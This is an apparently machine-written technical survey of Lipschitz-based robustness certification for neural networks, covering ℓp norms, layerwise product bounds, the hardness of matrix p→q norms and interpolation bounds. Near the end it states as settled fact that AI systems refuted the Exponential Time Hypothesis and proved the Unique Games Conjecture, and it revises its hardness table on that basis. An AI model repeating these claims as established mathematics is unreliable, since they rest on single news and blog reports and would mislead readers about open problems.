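# Lipschitz certification of neural networks beyond ReLU and the Euclidean norm

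## How a Lipschitz bound certifies a prediction

Lipschitz certification is a method for proving that a neural network's prediction stays the same under every sufficiently small change of its input. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. If the highest class score leads the others by more than an input change of a given size can close, no change of that size can alter the prediction. Computing the constant takes some work, but after that each prediction can be certified with a single run of the network.

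Interest in such proofs began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that image classifiers mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke many of them. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call this a cat-and-mouse game and argue that proofs offer a way out. Deciding exactly whether a deep network's prediction is stable is NP-complete, so exact methods scale poorly to modern networks. A Lipschitz bound is faster to compute and never certifies an unstable prediction, though it may fail to certify a stable one.

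Researchers have developed the method most for networks that use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and for input changes measured by Euclidean length. But the basic argument works in any norm and for any activation with a finite Lipschitz constant. The difficulty is in computing a real network's Lipschitz constant and keeping it small.

### Norms, margins and radii

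Write δ for the change to the input, the perturbation, and d for the number of input coordinates. For p ≥ 1 the ℓp norm of δ is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p),

and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest |δᵢ|. The usual choices are p = 1, 2 and ∞, and they describe different kinds of tampering. For images, as Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, ℓ∞ perturbations change every pixel slightly, ℓ1 perturbations concentrate on a few pixels, and ℓ2 perturbations fall in between.

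Each p has a dual exponent q, fixed by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of 2 is 2, and 1 and ∞ are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality uses the dual norms to bound an inner product, |⟨u, δ⟩| ≤ ‖u‖q ‖δ‖p, and for every u some nonzero δ attains the bound. If u is the gradient of a score, ⟨u, δ⟩ is the first-order change in the score that δ causes, so the ℓq norm of the gradient measures sensitivity to ℓp perturbations.

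A classifier computes a vector of scores F(x), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

once someone has named a norm for each side. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, write the constant with a subscript p→q when inputs carry the ℓp norm and outputs the ℓq norm. (In that notation q is simply the output norm, not the dual exponent.) The predicted label itself jumps at every decision boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The constant always belongs to the scores, and in practice to the scores before the final softmax, the step that turns them into probabilities.

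The margin at x is the highest class score minus the second highest. A certified radius is a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Certifying a prediction is of no use unless the prediction is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and a confidently wrong prediction can be very stable.

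### The certificate

Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L with ℓp on both sides. Let y be the predicted class, j any rival, and v = F(x + δ) − F(x) the movement of the scores. The lead of y over j changes by v_y − v_j, which is the inner product of v with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has ℓq norm 2^(1/q). By Hölder's inequality,

|v_y − v_j| ≤ 2^(1/q) ‖v‖p ≤ 2^(1/q) L ‖δ‖p.

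The lead survives as long as the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, so the prediction cannot change while

‖δ‖p < margin / (L · 2^(1/q)).

Brau and colleagues state the result in this form for every p. The factor 2^(1/q) accounts for two scores changing at once, and equals 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. The inequality is strict because a tie is possible at exactly the certified radius.

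The network F(x) = relu(W₁x), with two inputs, two classes and W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], is small enough to check by hand. At x = (1, 1) the scores are (2, 0), so the margin is 2. The nearest tie is at (1, 0), where both scores equal 1. Reaching it changes only one coordinate, by 1, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 1 in all three norms. ReLU never increases distances (the next subsection explains why), so L is at most the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector.

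| Norm | 2^(1/q) | Largest stretch of W₁ | Bound on the score difference | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 2 (largest column sum) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | √2 (largest singular value) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 2 (largest row sum) | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sums are of absolute values. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates are exact, but the ℓ∞ certificate covers only half the distance. To lower the first score as fast as ℓ∞ allows, a perturbation must reduce both inputs. To raise the second score as fast as possible, it must raise the first input and reduce the second. The bound of 4 allows for both at once, which no perturbation can achieve.

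The remedy is to bound the score difference F_y − F_j rather than the whole score vector. In the example, the gradient of that difference is (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) or zero, depending on the region. Its ℓ1 norm never exceeds 2, so the ℓ∞ radius becomes 2/2 = 1, which is exact.

Hein and Andriushchenko derived their guarantee this way, for any p. They write the change in F_y − F_j as an integral of its gradient along the line from x to x + δ, apply Hölder's inequality inside the integral, and replace the gradient norm by its maximum over a ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is the smaller of R and the margin divided by that maximum, and R can be chosen to make this radius as large as possible. For linear classifiers, it equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. Their theorem requires differentiable scores, which excludes ReLU networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018),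 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, removed this restriction by using one-sided directional derivatives. They also gave a shorter argument. The graph of a function with Lipschitz constant L stays inside a double cone of slope ±L, so a margin of size m cannot reach zero within distance m/L. Their CLEVER score estimates the Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so CLEVER estimates a certified radius without proving it.

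For deep networks, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) propose a compromise in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that takes little computation. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last linear layer by L_sub and treat the last layer exactly. The lead of y over j then changes by at most L_sub ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, where w_y and w_j are the rows of the last weight matrix. Classes with similar rows therefore get larger radii than the general formula gives.

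The margin means very little without a value for L. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

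### Multiplying the layers

No one can read off the Lipschitz constant of a deep network from its weights, but constants multiply when functions compose. For two layers f and g,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(g) ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(g) Lip(f) ‖x − x′‖.

Repeating this step through all the layers gives the product bound, which states that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Bias terms cancel in the differences, so they do not affect the bound.

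Szegedy and colleagues introduced the product bound to deep learning. The Lipschitz constant of a layer relu(Wx + b) is at most the norm of W, because |max(0, a) − max(0, b)| ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers. They used this inequality for Euclidean distance, but it holds in each coordinate separately, so ReLU does not increase distances in any ℓp norm. The same argument applies to any coordinatewise activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

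Szegedy and colleagues then computed Euclidean bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the day. The bounds range from 2.75 for the first convolution to 11 for the fifth, and their product is about 790,000. Dividing a margin of 10 by a number that large gives a certified radius too small to cover any visible change. They point out that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out. Cisse and colleagues note more generally in *Parseval Networks* (2017) that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth.

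Some of that growth is an artefact of multiplying. The product bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most arrives at the next layer as the direction that layer stretches most, and usually it doesn't. The small example shows that the resulting gap depends on the norm. Adding a second copy of W₁ after the ReLU gives W₁ relu(W₁x). In ℓ2 the product bound is √2 · √2 = 2, which is also the true constant. In ℓ∞ the product bound is 2 · 2 = 4, but the true constant is still 2. W₁ is a multiple of a Euclidean isometry (a map that preserves all distances), so in ℓ2 it stretches every direction equally and the product bound is exact. In ℓ∞ the directions W₁ stretches most are the corners of a square, and W₁ sends those corners to points on the axes, where a second copy stretches much less.

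### Which matrix norms qualify

The product bound turns certification into a question about weight matrices, and many quantities go by the name of matrix norm. A number N(W) is usable for a layer only if

‖Wv‖ ≤ N(W) ‖v‖ for every vector v,

in the norms chosen for the layer's output and input. The smallest such number is by definition the induced norm, so any valid substitute has to be at least as large. The substitutes are worth having, because some induced norms are very hard to compute.

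The norm that measures one layer's output must also be the norm that measures the next layer's input. A layer's input and output norms can differ. For example, a first layer with a bound from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, middle layers from ℓ2 to ℓ2 and a last layer from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ give a valid bound from ℓ∞ to ℓ∞, provided each activation is non-expansive in the norm used at that point.

The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is a valid Lipschitz bound in ℓ2. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never less than the largest singular value, the spectral norm. For W₁ it is 2 instead of √2, which gives a correct but weaker certificate, with a radius of about 0.71 instead of 1. The Frobenius norm is not a valid bound in ℓ∞. A single row of n ones has Frobenius norm √n, but it maps the all-ones vector, whose ℓ∞ norm is 1, to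 n.

The largest absolute entry of a weight matrix is not a valid Lipschitz bound, even in ℓ2. For W₁ it equals 1, and using L = 1 in the formula would give a radius of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. But the perturbation (0, −1.2), which has length 1.2, moves the input to (1, −0.2), where the scores are (0.8, 1.2) and the prediction changes to the second class. The appendix of *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) corrects the bound. If no entry exceeds m in absolute value, each row of length J has Euclidean norm at most √J · m, and a matrix with I such rows has spectral norm at most √(IJ) · m. For W₁ the corrected value is 2. For one of AlexNet's 4096-by-4096 layers, the correction factor is 4096, which makes the bound valid but nearly useless.

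The largest entry of a weight matrix is its induced norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, so it bounds how much the matrix can stretch an input measured in ℓ1 when the output is measured in ℓ∞. These bounds cannot be multiplied across layers, because one layer's output is bounded in ℓ∞ and the next layer's bound requires its input to be measured in ℓ1. For example, W₁W₁ is twice the identity, so its largest entry is 2, but the product of the two factors' largest entries is 1.

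### Moving a guarantee between norms

Since the ℓ2 theory is the best developed, a natural shortcut is to certify in ℓ2 and translate. Every vector satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand inequality implies that an ℓ2 radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. The ℓ2 radius alone cannot guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius, because a perturbation that changes every coordinate by r/√d has Euclidean length exactly r. In two dimensions, the conversion reduces the radius only by a factor of √2. The ℓ2 radius of 1 in the worked example gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.71, which is larger than the 0.5 from the direct ℓ∞ calculation.

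For images, converting a certified radius between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gives weak guarantees in both directions. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3072 values, so converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √3072, or about 55.4. A common ℓ2 radius in the literature, 36/255, becomes about 0.65/255 in ℓ∞. That is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel (1/255), while the usual ℓ∞ target is 8/255. To reach that target by conversion, a network would need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, more than twelve times larger than 36/255. An ℓ∞ radius carries over to ℓ2 unchanged, so 8/255 in ℓ∞ gives only 8/255 in ℓ2, well short of 36/255.

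Measurements on trained networks show a similar result. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for certified robustness in either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ and evaluated each in the other norm, using interval bounds instead of Lipschitz constants. The network trained for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 had 0% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the network trained for ℓ∞ had 6.0% at the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At 0% certified accuracy, the verifier proved robustness for none of the correctly classified images, though attacks may still fail on some of them.

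Two guarantees together are worth much more than either alone. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, start from an ℓ1 radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ radius ε∞ at the same input, with neither ball inside the other, and ask what follows for the norms in between. The standard norm inequalities give an ℓp radius of

max{ε∞, ε₁ / d^(1−1/p)}.

The exact answer for the union of the two balls is

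(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p),

which is barely larger when d is large. The gain comes from the convex hull of the two balls, the set of all points lying between points of one and points of the other. An affine classifier splits space into half-spaces, and a half-space that contains both balls also contains their hull. Croce and Hein prove that the largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

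ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q is the dual exponent. The dimension has dropped out. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number the expression simplifies to ε₁^(1/p) · ε∞^(1/q), and for p = 2 that is the geometric mean √(ε₁ε∞).

Croce and Hein use ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255 for CIFAR-10. With these values, the ℓ2 radius is 0.036 from the norm inequalities, 0.037 from the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, and 0.125 from their convex hull.

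A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so their theorem for networks caps both radii at the distance from x to the boundary of the affine piece containing it. A global Lipschitz bound allows the same step without that cap. If F_y − F_j has Lipschitz constants L₁ for ℓ1 perturbations and L∞ for ℓ∞ perturbations, then by the triangle inequality a perturbation u + v changes F_y − F_j by at most L₁‖u‖₁ + L∞‖v‖∞. The perturbation to any point in the hull of the two certified balls can be split so that this sum is at most the margin. A network with small constants in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ therefore has a dimension-free certificate for every ℓp in between, whatever its activation function.

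Croce and Hein turned their result into a training penalty that pushes decision boundaries and the edges of affine pieces away from the training points in both norms. They then ran existing verifiers on 1,000 test images per dataset, counting an image as certified only if its prediction was verified on all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls around it. On CIFAR-10, at least 35.4% of images were correctly classified and certified, compared with at most 2% for every other training method in the comparison. The radii were small (2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞), and ordinary test error was high, at 47%.

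### How ReLU and the Euclidean norm became standard

Global bounds had a poor reputation at first. Hein and Andriushchenko argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Its global Lipschitz constant would therefore reflect only the sharp transitions, not the flat regions where the data lie. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

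Tsuzuku and colleagues addressed the problem through training. They chose the ℓ2 norm because it was among the most common measures of similarity. It also let them use the power method (repeated multiplication by a matrix and its transpose) to approximate spectral norms quickly. Before computing the training loss, they added √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class, so the loss was small only when the margin was large enough to certify radius c. They estimated that this added about as much computation as one more image per training batch.

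They also measured what makes the bound loose. In an ordinarily trained network, the product bound was 39.9 times their estimate of the true global constant. The global constant was only 1.13 times the local one, and the remaining gap to the smallest perturbation found by an attack was a factor of 1.82. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, so 39.9 may overstate the first gap. Even so, by these estimates most of the looseness comes from multiplying the layers' constants together, where training can reduce it, and little comes from using a global constant.

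Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a local bound certifies a finite set of points, another classifier exists that makes the same predictions there and certifies all of them through its global constant. This classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the decision boundary, so it has no flat regions or sharp transitions. They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

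GloRo Nets have an extra output for "cannot certify". Its score is the highest that the product bound allows any rival class to reach, relative to the leading class, within radius ε. Since this output is never the correct answer, ordinary training penalises the network whenever its constant is too large or its margin too small. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, the method reached 58.4% certified accuracy, against 51.3% for the best earlier deterministic method in the comparison. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds, while a leading method based on convex relaxation took about 42 minutes. The product bound on the trained network was 15.8, and a lower estimate of its true constant was 11.0. With standard training, the bound for the same architecture was of the order of ten million.

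These figures are valid only if the spectral norm is correct. The power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and therefore overstates the certified radius. This is one of the weaknesses that led later researchers to formally verify a certifier.

By then, the focus on ReLU came mostly from rival certification methods, which tailored their analysis to it. Leino and colleagues needed only a bound on the activation's Lipschitz constant, so they could use other activations. They got their best results with MinMax (also called MaxMin), which sorts its inputs in pairs and substantially improved on ReLU. The preference for ℓ2 was better justified. They note that their construction also applies to ℓ∞, but they found the corresponding product bound loose there, and methods designed specifically for ℓ∞ already worked well.

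## Which matrix norms can be computed or safely bounded

The product bound needs the induced norm of each weight matrix, or an upper bound on it. A short formula gives the exact norm when the input norm is ℓ1, when the output norm is ℓ∞, or when both are ℓ2. For most other pairs, the exact norm is NP-hard to compute. An upper bound still gives a valid certificate, but the looser the bound, the smaller the certified radius.

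‖A‖p→q is the largest factor by which a matrix A stretches a vector when the input is measured in the ℓp norm and the output in the ℓq norm. p* denotes the dual exponent of p, since q now denotes the output norm. W₁ is still [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

### The norms with exact formulas

The 1→q norm is the largest ℓq norm of a column. The vector Ax is a sum of the columns a₁, …, aₙ weighted by the coordinates of x, so by the triangle inequality

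‖Ax‖q ≤ |x₁| ‖a₁‖q + … + |xₙ| ‖aₙ‖q ≤ ‖x‖1 · max ‖aⱼ‖q.

A vector with a single 1 in the position of the largest column attains the bound.

The p→∞ norm of a matrix A is the largest ℓp* norm of its rows. Each coordinate of Ax is the inner product of a row r with x. Hölder's inequality bounds its absolute value by ‖r‖p* ‖x‖p, and some nonzero x attains this bound for the row with the largest ℓp* norm.

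The row and column formulas follow from each other by duality. The norms ‖A‖p→q and ‖Aᵀ‖q*→p* are equal because both are the maximum of ⟨y, Ax⟩ over all x with ‖x‖p ≤ 1 and all y with ‖y‖q* ≤ 1. Every result for exponents above 2 therefore has a counterpart for exponents below 2.

For the 2→2 norm, ‖Ax‖₂² = ⟨x, AᵀAx⟩. Because AᵀA is symmetric, the maximum of this expression over unit vectors is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The norm is the square root of that eigenvalue, i.e. the largest singular value of A. According to *Estimating the Matrix p→q Norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023), these are the only cases anyone can compute efficiently for arbitrary matrices. A chain of layers that uses the same norm throughout therefore has exact factors only for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

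Matrix norms differ in how much computation they need and in whether a program can calculate them exactly. For a 4096-by-4096 layer, a row-sum or column-sum formula reads each of the roughly 17 million entries once, while a full singular value decomposition takes some multiple of 4096³, or about 69 billion, operations. Iterative methods for the spectral norm need only about 34 million multiplications per step, but the number of steps depends on the matrix. If the weights are fractions, a row sum is also a fraction, and a program can calculate it exactly. The spectral norm is usually irrational, so a program returns an approximation, and a certifier has to know whether the approximation is above or below the true value.

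Some perturbations do not fit a plain ℓp norm, such as those of a sensor with a different tolerance on each channel. *The Generalized Matrix Norm Problem* (Kulmburg, 2025) studies inputs measured by ‖Bx‖p for a fixed matrix B. If B is square and invertible, substituting z = Bx turns the problem into computing ‖AB⁻¹‖p→q. All the formulas above then apply, and only the first layer of the network changes. If B has more rows than columns, the row formula still works but requires more computation, because the norm of a row r becomes the smallest ‖β‖p* among the solutions of Bᵀβ = r, which is a convex optimisation problem. The column formula does not extend this way in general, because the unit ball can have a huge number of corners.

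### Why the other norms are hard

The link between matrix norms and hard problems is easiest to see for the ∞→1 norm. The maximum cut of a graph, which is NP-hard to find, is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when its vertices are split. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix p-Norms Are NP-Hard to Approximate If p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, encode it in a matrix M with one row per edge and one column per vertex. Each row has +1 in the column for one endpoint of its edge, −1 in the column for the other, and zeros elsewhere.

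The ∞→1 norm of M is the maximum of ‖Mx‖1 over the cube of vectors whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube. A corner gives every vertex the value +1 or −1 and so divides the vertices into two groups. An edge within a group contributes 0 to ‖Mx‖1, and an edge between the groups contributes 2. Hence

‖M‖∞→1 = 2 · (maximum cut).

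For a triangle, M has rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). At most two of the three edges can cross between groups, so the norm is 4. Approximating the maximum cut to better than a factor of 17/16 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the ∞→1 norm to within 3% unless P = NP.

The p→p norms need another step, because the ℓp ball has no corners when p lies strictly between 1 and ∞. Hendrickx and Olshevsky put a large multiple of a second matrix on top of M. They build the second matrix from copies of W₁ with its rows swapped, and rely on the inequality

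|x + y|^p + |x − y|^p ≤ 2^(p−1) (|x|^p + |y|^p) for p ≥ 2,

which is an equality when |x| = |y|. The second matrix therefore stretches vectors of +1s and −1s more than any others, and all of them equally. The best vector for the combined matrix has to lie close to one of these sign vectors, and M then decides between them by the size of the cut.

Their theorem excludes algorithms that can reach whatever accuracy is requested in reasonable time. It left open whether a fixed error, such as 10%, is achievable. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010), in *Approximating Matrix p-norms*, used amplification to show that this is hard too. The p→p norm of the tensor product A ⊗ A is the square of the norm of A. So if it is hard to tell a norm of 1 from a norm of 1.01, taking the tensor product of k copies of A shows that it is also hard to tell 1 from 1.01^k.

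Neither argument covers norms with p < q, where a vector concentrated on a few coordinates can give a large value without encoding a solution to the original hard problem. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms*, avoided this obstacle when p and q lie on the same side of 2. For 2 < p < q, they start from a hard p→2 problem and multiply the matrix by a tall random one that maps ℓ2 into ℓq with almost no distortion, which produces an equally hard p→q problem.

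In the table, n is the size of the matrix, ε is any positive number, and quasi-polynomial time means 2 raised to a power of log n. The same-side rows leave out 1→1 and ∞→∞, which are easy to compute.

| Norm | What no fast algorithm can do | Assumption | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞→1 | Compute it exactly | P ≠ NP | Rohn |
| p→q with p > q | Compute it exactly | P ≠ NP | Steinberg |
| p→p, rational p other than 1 and 2 | Reach relative error ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε | P ≠ NP | Hendrickx and Olshevsky |
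| p→q with p ≥ q, both on the same side of 2 | Approximate within any constant factor | P ≠ NP | Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan |
| As above | Approximate within 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) | NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms | Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan |
| p→q with p < q, both strictly between 1 and 2 or both finite and above 2 | Approximate within any constant factor | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms | Bhattiprolu and colleagues |
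| As above | Approximate within 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) | NP problems have no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms | Bhattiprolu and colleagues |
| 2→4 | Approximate within 1 + 1/n^c, for some constant c | P ≠ NP | Barak and colleagues |
| 2→4 | Approximate within roughly 2^√(log n) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Barak and colleagues |

The last row depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reported in October that an OpenAI system had refuted the hypothesis and formalised the refutation in the proof checker Lean. The implication that Barak and colleagues proved is still correct, but its premise is false, so it no longer supports the row. A weaker premise might be enough, because for slowly growing factors their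 argument gave a lower bound of nearly n^(log n) steps, far more than polynomial. An algorithm can be much faster than exponential time and still much slower than quasi-polynomial. The other rows do not depend on the hypothesis.

This leaves very little proved about the hardness of the 2→4 norm, but the known algorithms don't come close to a constant-factor approximation either. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, reach a factor of d^(1/8) for a matrix with d columns, and they ask whether d^ε is possible for every ε > 0. Their result improves on earlier guarantees for tall matrices. With d² rows, interpolation (described below) gives a factor of d^(1/4), and combining an algorithm by Guth and colleagues with a step that removes redundant rows gives d^(1/6). For a square 4096-by-4096 layer, however,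 the algorithm by Guth and colleagues has the best guarantee of the three, a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.8 for both interpolation and Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm.

### Where a constant factor is possible

When q ≤ 2 ≤ p, a fast algorithm can approximate the p→q norm to within a constant factor. The ∞→1 norm is the maximum of the sum of aᵢⱼ yᵢ xⱼ over all choices of signs xⱼ and yᵢ. A semidefinite program replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of signs with an inner product. Signs are a special case of unit vectors, so the program's optimum is never below the norm, and a certifier can safely use it as an upper bound. By Grothendieck's inequality, the optimum is at most a constant K_G times the norm. Ghosh (2025), in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, places K_G between about 1.676 and 1.783 and notes that it bounds the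 approximation factor for every pair with q ≤ 2 ≤ p.

No fast algorithm can approximate the ∞→1 norm within a factor smaller than K_G unless P = NP. Raghavendra and Steurer first proved this assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the hardness of certain constraint problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, with a Lean certificate, that OpenAI released in October 2026, so the result no longer needs the assumption. Guth and colleagues give the constant for this region as π/2 (about 1.571), which is too small for real matrices.

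Some pairs in the region have better constants. For p→2 the best possible factor is 1/γ, where γ is the p*-th root of the average of |g|^p* for a standard normal variable g. At p = ∞ this is √(π/2), about 1.25. A certifier for ℓ∞ perturbations could therefore bound the ℓ∞→ℓ2 norm of its first layer, overestimating it by at most about 25%, and use spectral norms for later layers. It can use this bound only once per chain, because the next layer already has ℓ2 inputs. The bound requires a semidefinite program, which is much slower to compute than a row sum.

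### What hardness means for a certifier

Despite the hardness results in the table, a network can still be certified against ℓ4 perturbations through its layer norms, because a certifier needs only an upper bound N(W) ≥ ‖W‖4→4, and such bounds are easy to compute. But a fast method that always returned an N(W) between ‖W‖4→4 and 10 · ‖W‖4→4 would approximate the norm within a constant factor, which is NP-hard. So, unless P = NP, every fast and sound method overestimates the norm of some matrices by more than a factor of 10.

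The theorems guarantee only that such matrices exist. The matrices in the proofs encode graph problems, and nobody has shown that trained weights resemble them. Training can also adapt the weights to the bound, as it did for the GloRo networks in the previous section. Training with a looser bound for ℓ4 would likewise favor weights that make that bound small.

For matrices with up to 10,000 rows and columns, Guth and colleagues guarantee an estimate within a factor of 5.03 of any p→q norm, and within 2.72 for the 2→4 norm. Their method estimates the norm from below, as the largest stretch among a set of test vectors that includes the top singular vector and every row of the matrix. A certifier would therefore have to multiply every estimate by the worst-case factor to get a sound bound, even for matrices where the estimate was accurate. These factors are moderate for one layer, but over ten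 layers a factor of 5.03 grows to about ten million. Methods that bound the norm from above are more useful, since their error can be small when the matrix is favourable.

### Interpolating between easy norms

The Riesz–Thorin theorem bounds a hard norm by two easy ones. Suppose that, for some θ between 0 and 1,

1/p = (1 − θ)/p₀ + θ/p₁ and 1/q = (1 − θ)/q₀ + θ/q₁.

Then

‖A‖p→q ≤ (‖A‖p₀→q₀)^(1−θ) · (‖A‖p₁→q₁)^θ.

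The theorem concerns complex vectors, but the easy norms of a real matrix stay the same when complex inputs are allowed, so the bound is sound for real networks as well. For p→p norms with p ≥ 2, the natural endpoints are ℓ2 and ℓ∞:

‖A‖p→p ≤ (‖A‖2→2)^(2/p) · (‖A‖∞→∞)^(1−2/p).

For p below 2, duality gives the corresponding bound from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

For W₁ at p = 4, the inequality of Hendrickx and Olshevsky gives the true norm, 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. The spectral norm is √2 and the largest row sum is 2, so the interpolated bound is (√2)^(1/2) · 2^(1/2) = 2^(3/4), which equals the true norm. The same calculation gives the exact norm of W₁ for every p ≥ 2.

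Interpolation gives a loose bound when different parts of a matrix determine the two endpoint norms. Take a layer with 17 inputs and 17 outputs. The first output adds up the first 16 inputs with weight 1/8 each, and each of the other 16 outputs is half of the last input. The two parts share no inputs or outputs, so the 4→4 norm of the layer is the larger of the two parts' norms, which both equal 1. But the first part gives the layer a maximum row sum of 2 and the second gives it a spectral norm of 2, so the interpolation bound is 2. With n in place of 16, and weights scaled to keep both 4→4 norms at 1, the bound is n^(1/4). This is also the largest factor by which interpolation can overestimate the 4→4 norm of a square n-by-n matrix. For a layer of width 4096, the factor would be about 8.

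### Taking absolute values

Let |A| be the matrix of absolute values of the entries of A. Every coordinate of Ax is at most the corresponding coordinate of |A| |x| in absolute value, so

‖A‖p→q ≤ ‖ |A| ‖p→q.

This helps because non-negative matrices are tractable when p ≥ q, which includes all the p→p norms. (For p < q no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for them.) A fast algorithm is not enough by itself, since it might approach the norm from below. Fortunately, any vector z with positive coordinates gives an upper bound. For B = |A|, and with powers taken coordinate by coordinate,

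(‖B‖p→p)^p ≤ the largest coordinate of Bᵀ(Bz)^(p−1) / z^(p−1).

Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan prove a version of this for all p ≥ q. For p→p norms it follows from Hölder's inequality. For any non-negative vector v, write bᵢⱼvⱼ as the product of (bᵢⱼzⱼ)^(1/p*) and (bᵢⱼ)^(1/p) vⱼ zⱼ^(−1/p*). Summing over j and applying Hölder gives

((Bv)ᵢ)^p ≤ ((Bz)ᵢ)^(p−1) · Σⱼ bᵢⱼ vⱼ^p / zⱼ^(p−1).

Summing over i gives each vⱼ^p a weight equal to the j-th coordinate of Bᵀ(Bz)^(p−1) / z^(p−1). Replacing every weight with the largest one completes the proof.

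A certifier can check this bound with two matrix-vector products, even if the program that found z is unreliable. For the 17-by-17 layer, we can take z to be the vector of ones. Then Bz has first coordinate 2 and all others 1/2. Their cubes are 8 and 1/8, and every coordinate of Bᵀ(Bz)³ equals 1. The resulting bound is 1, which is the exact norm, while interpolation gave 2.

For W₁, interpolation gives the tighter bound. Every entry of |W₁| is 1, so its 4→4 norm is 2, and no choice of z can lower the absolute-value bound to 1.68. Taking absolute values discards cancellation between positive and negative weights. Nothing is lost if flipping the signs of some rows and columns can make every entry non-negative, but W₁ is among the smallest matrices for which this is impossible. The loss is greater for larger matrices of the same type. Let H be an n-by-n matrix of +1s and −1s with orthogonal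 rows. At p = 4 its true norm is n^(3/4), which interpolation gives exactly. Absolute values give n, which at width 4096 is again too large by a factor of 8. Since both methods are sound, a certifier can compute both bounds for each layer and keep the smaller.

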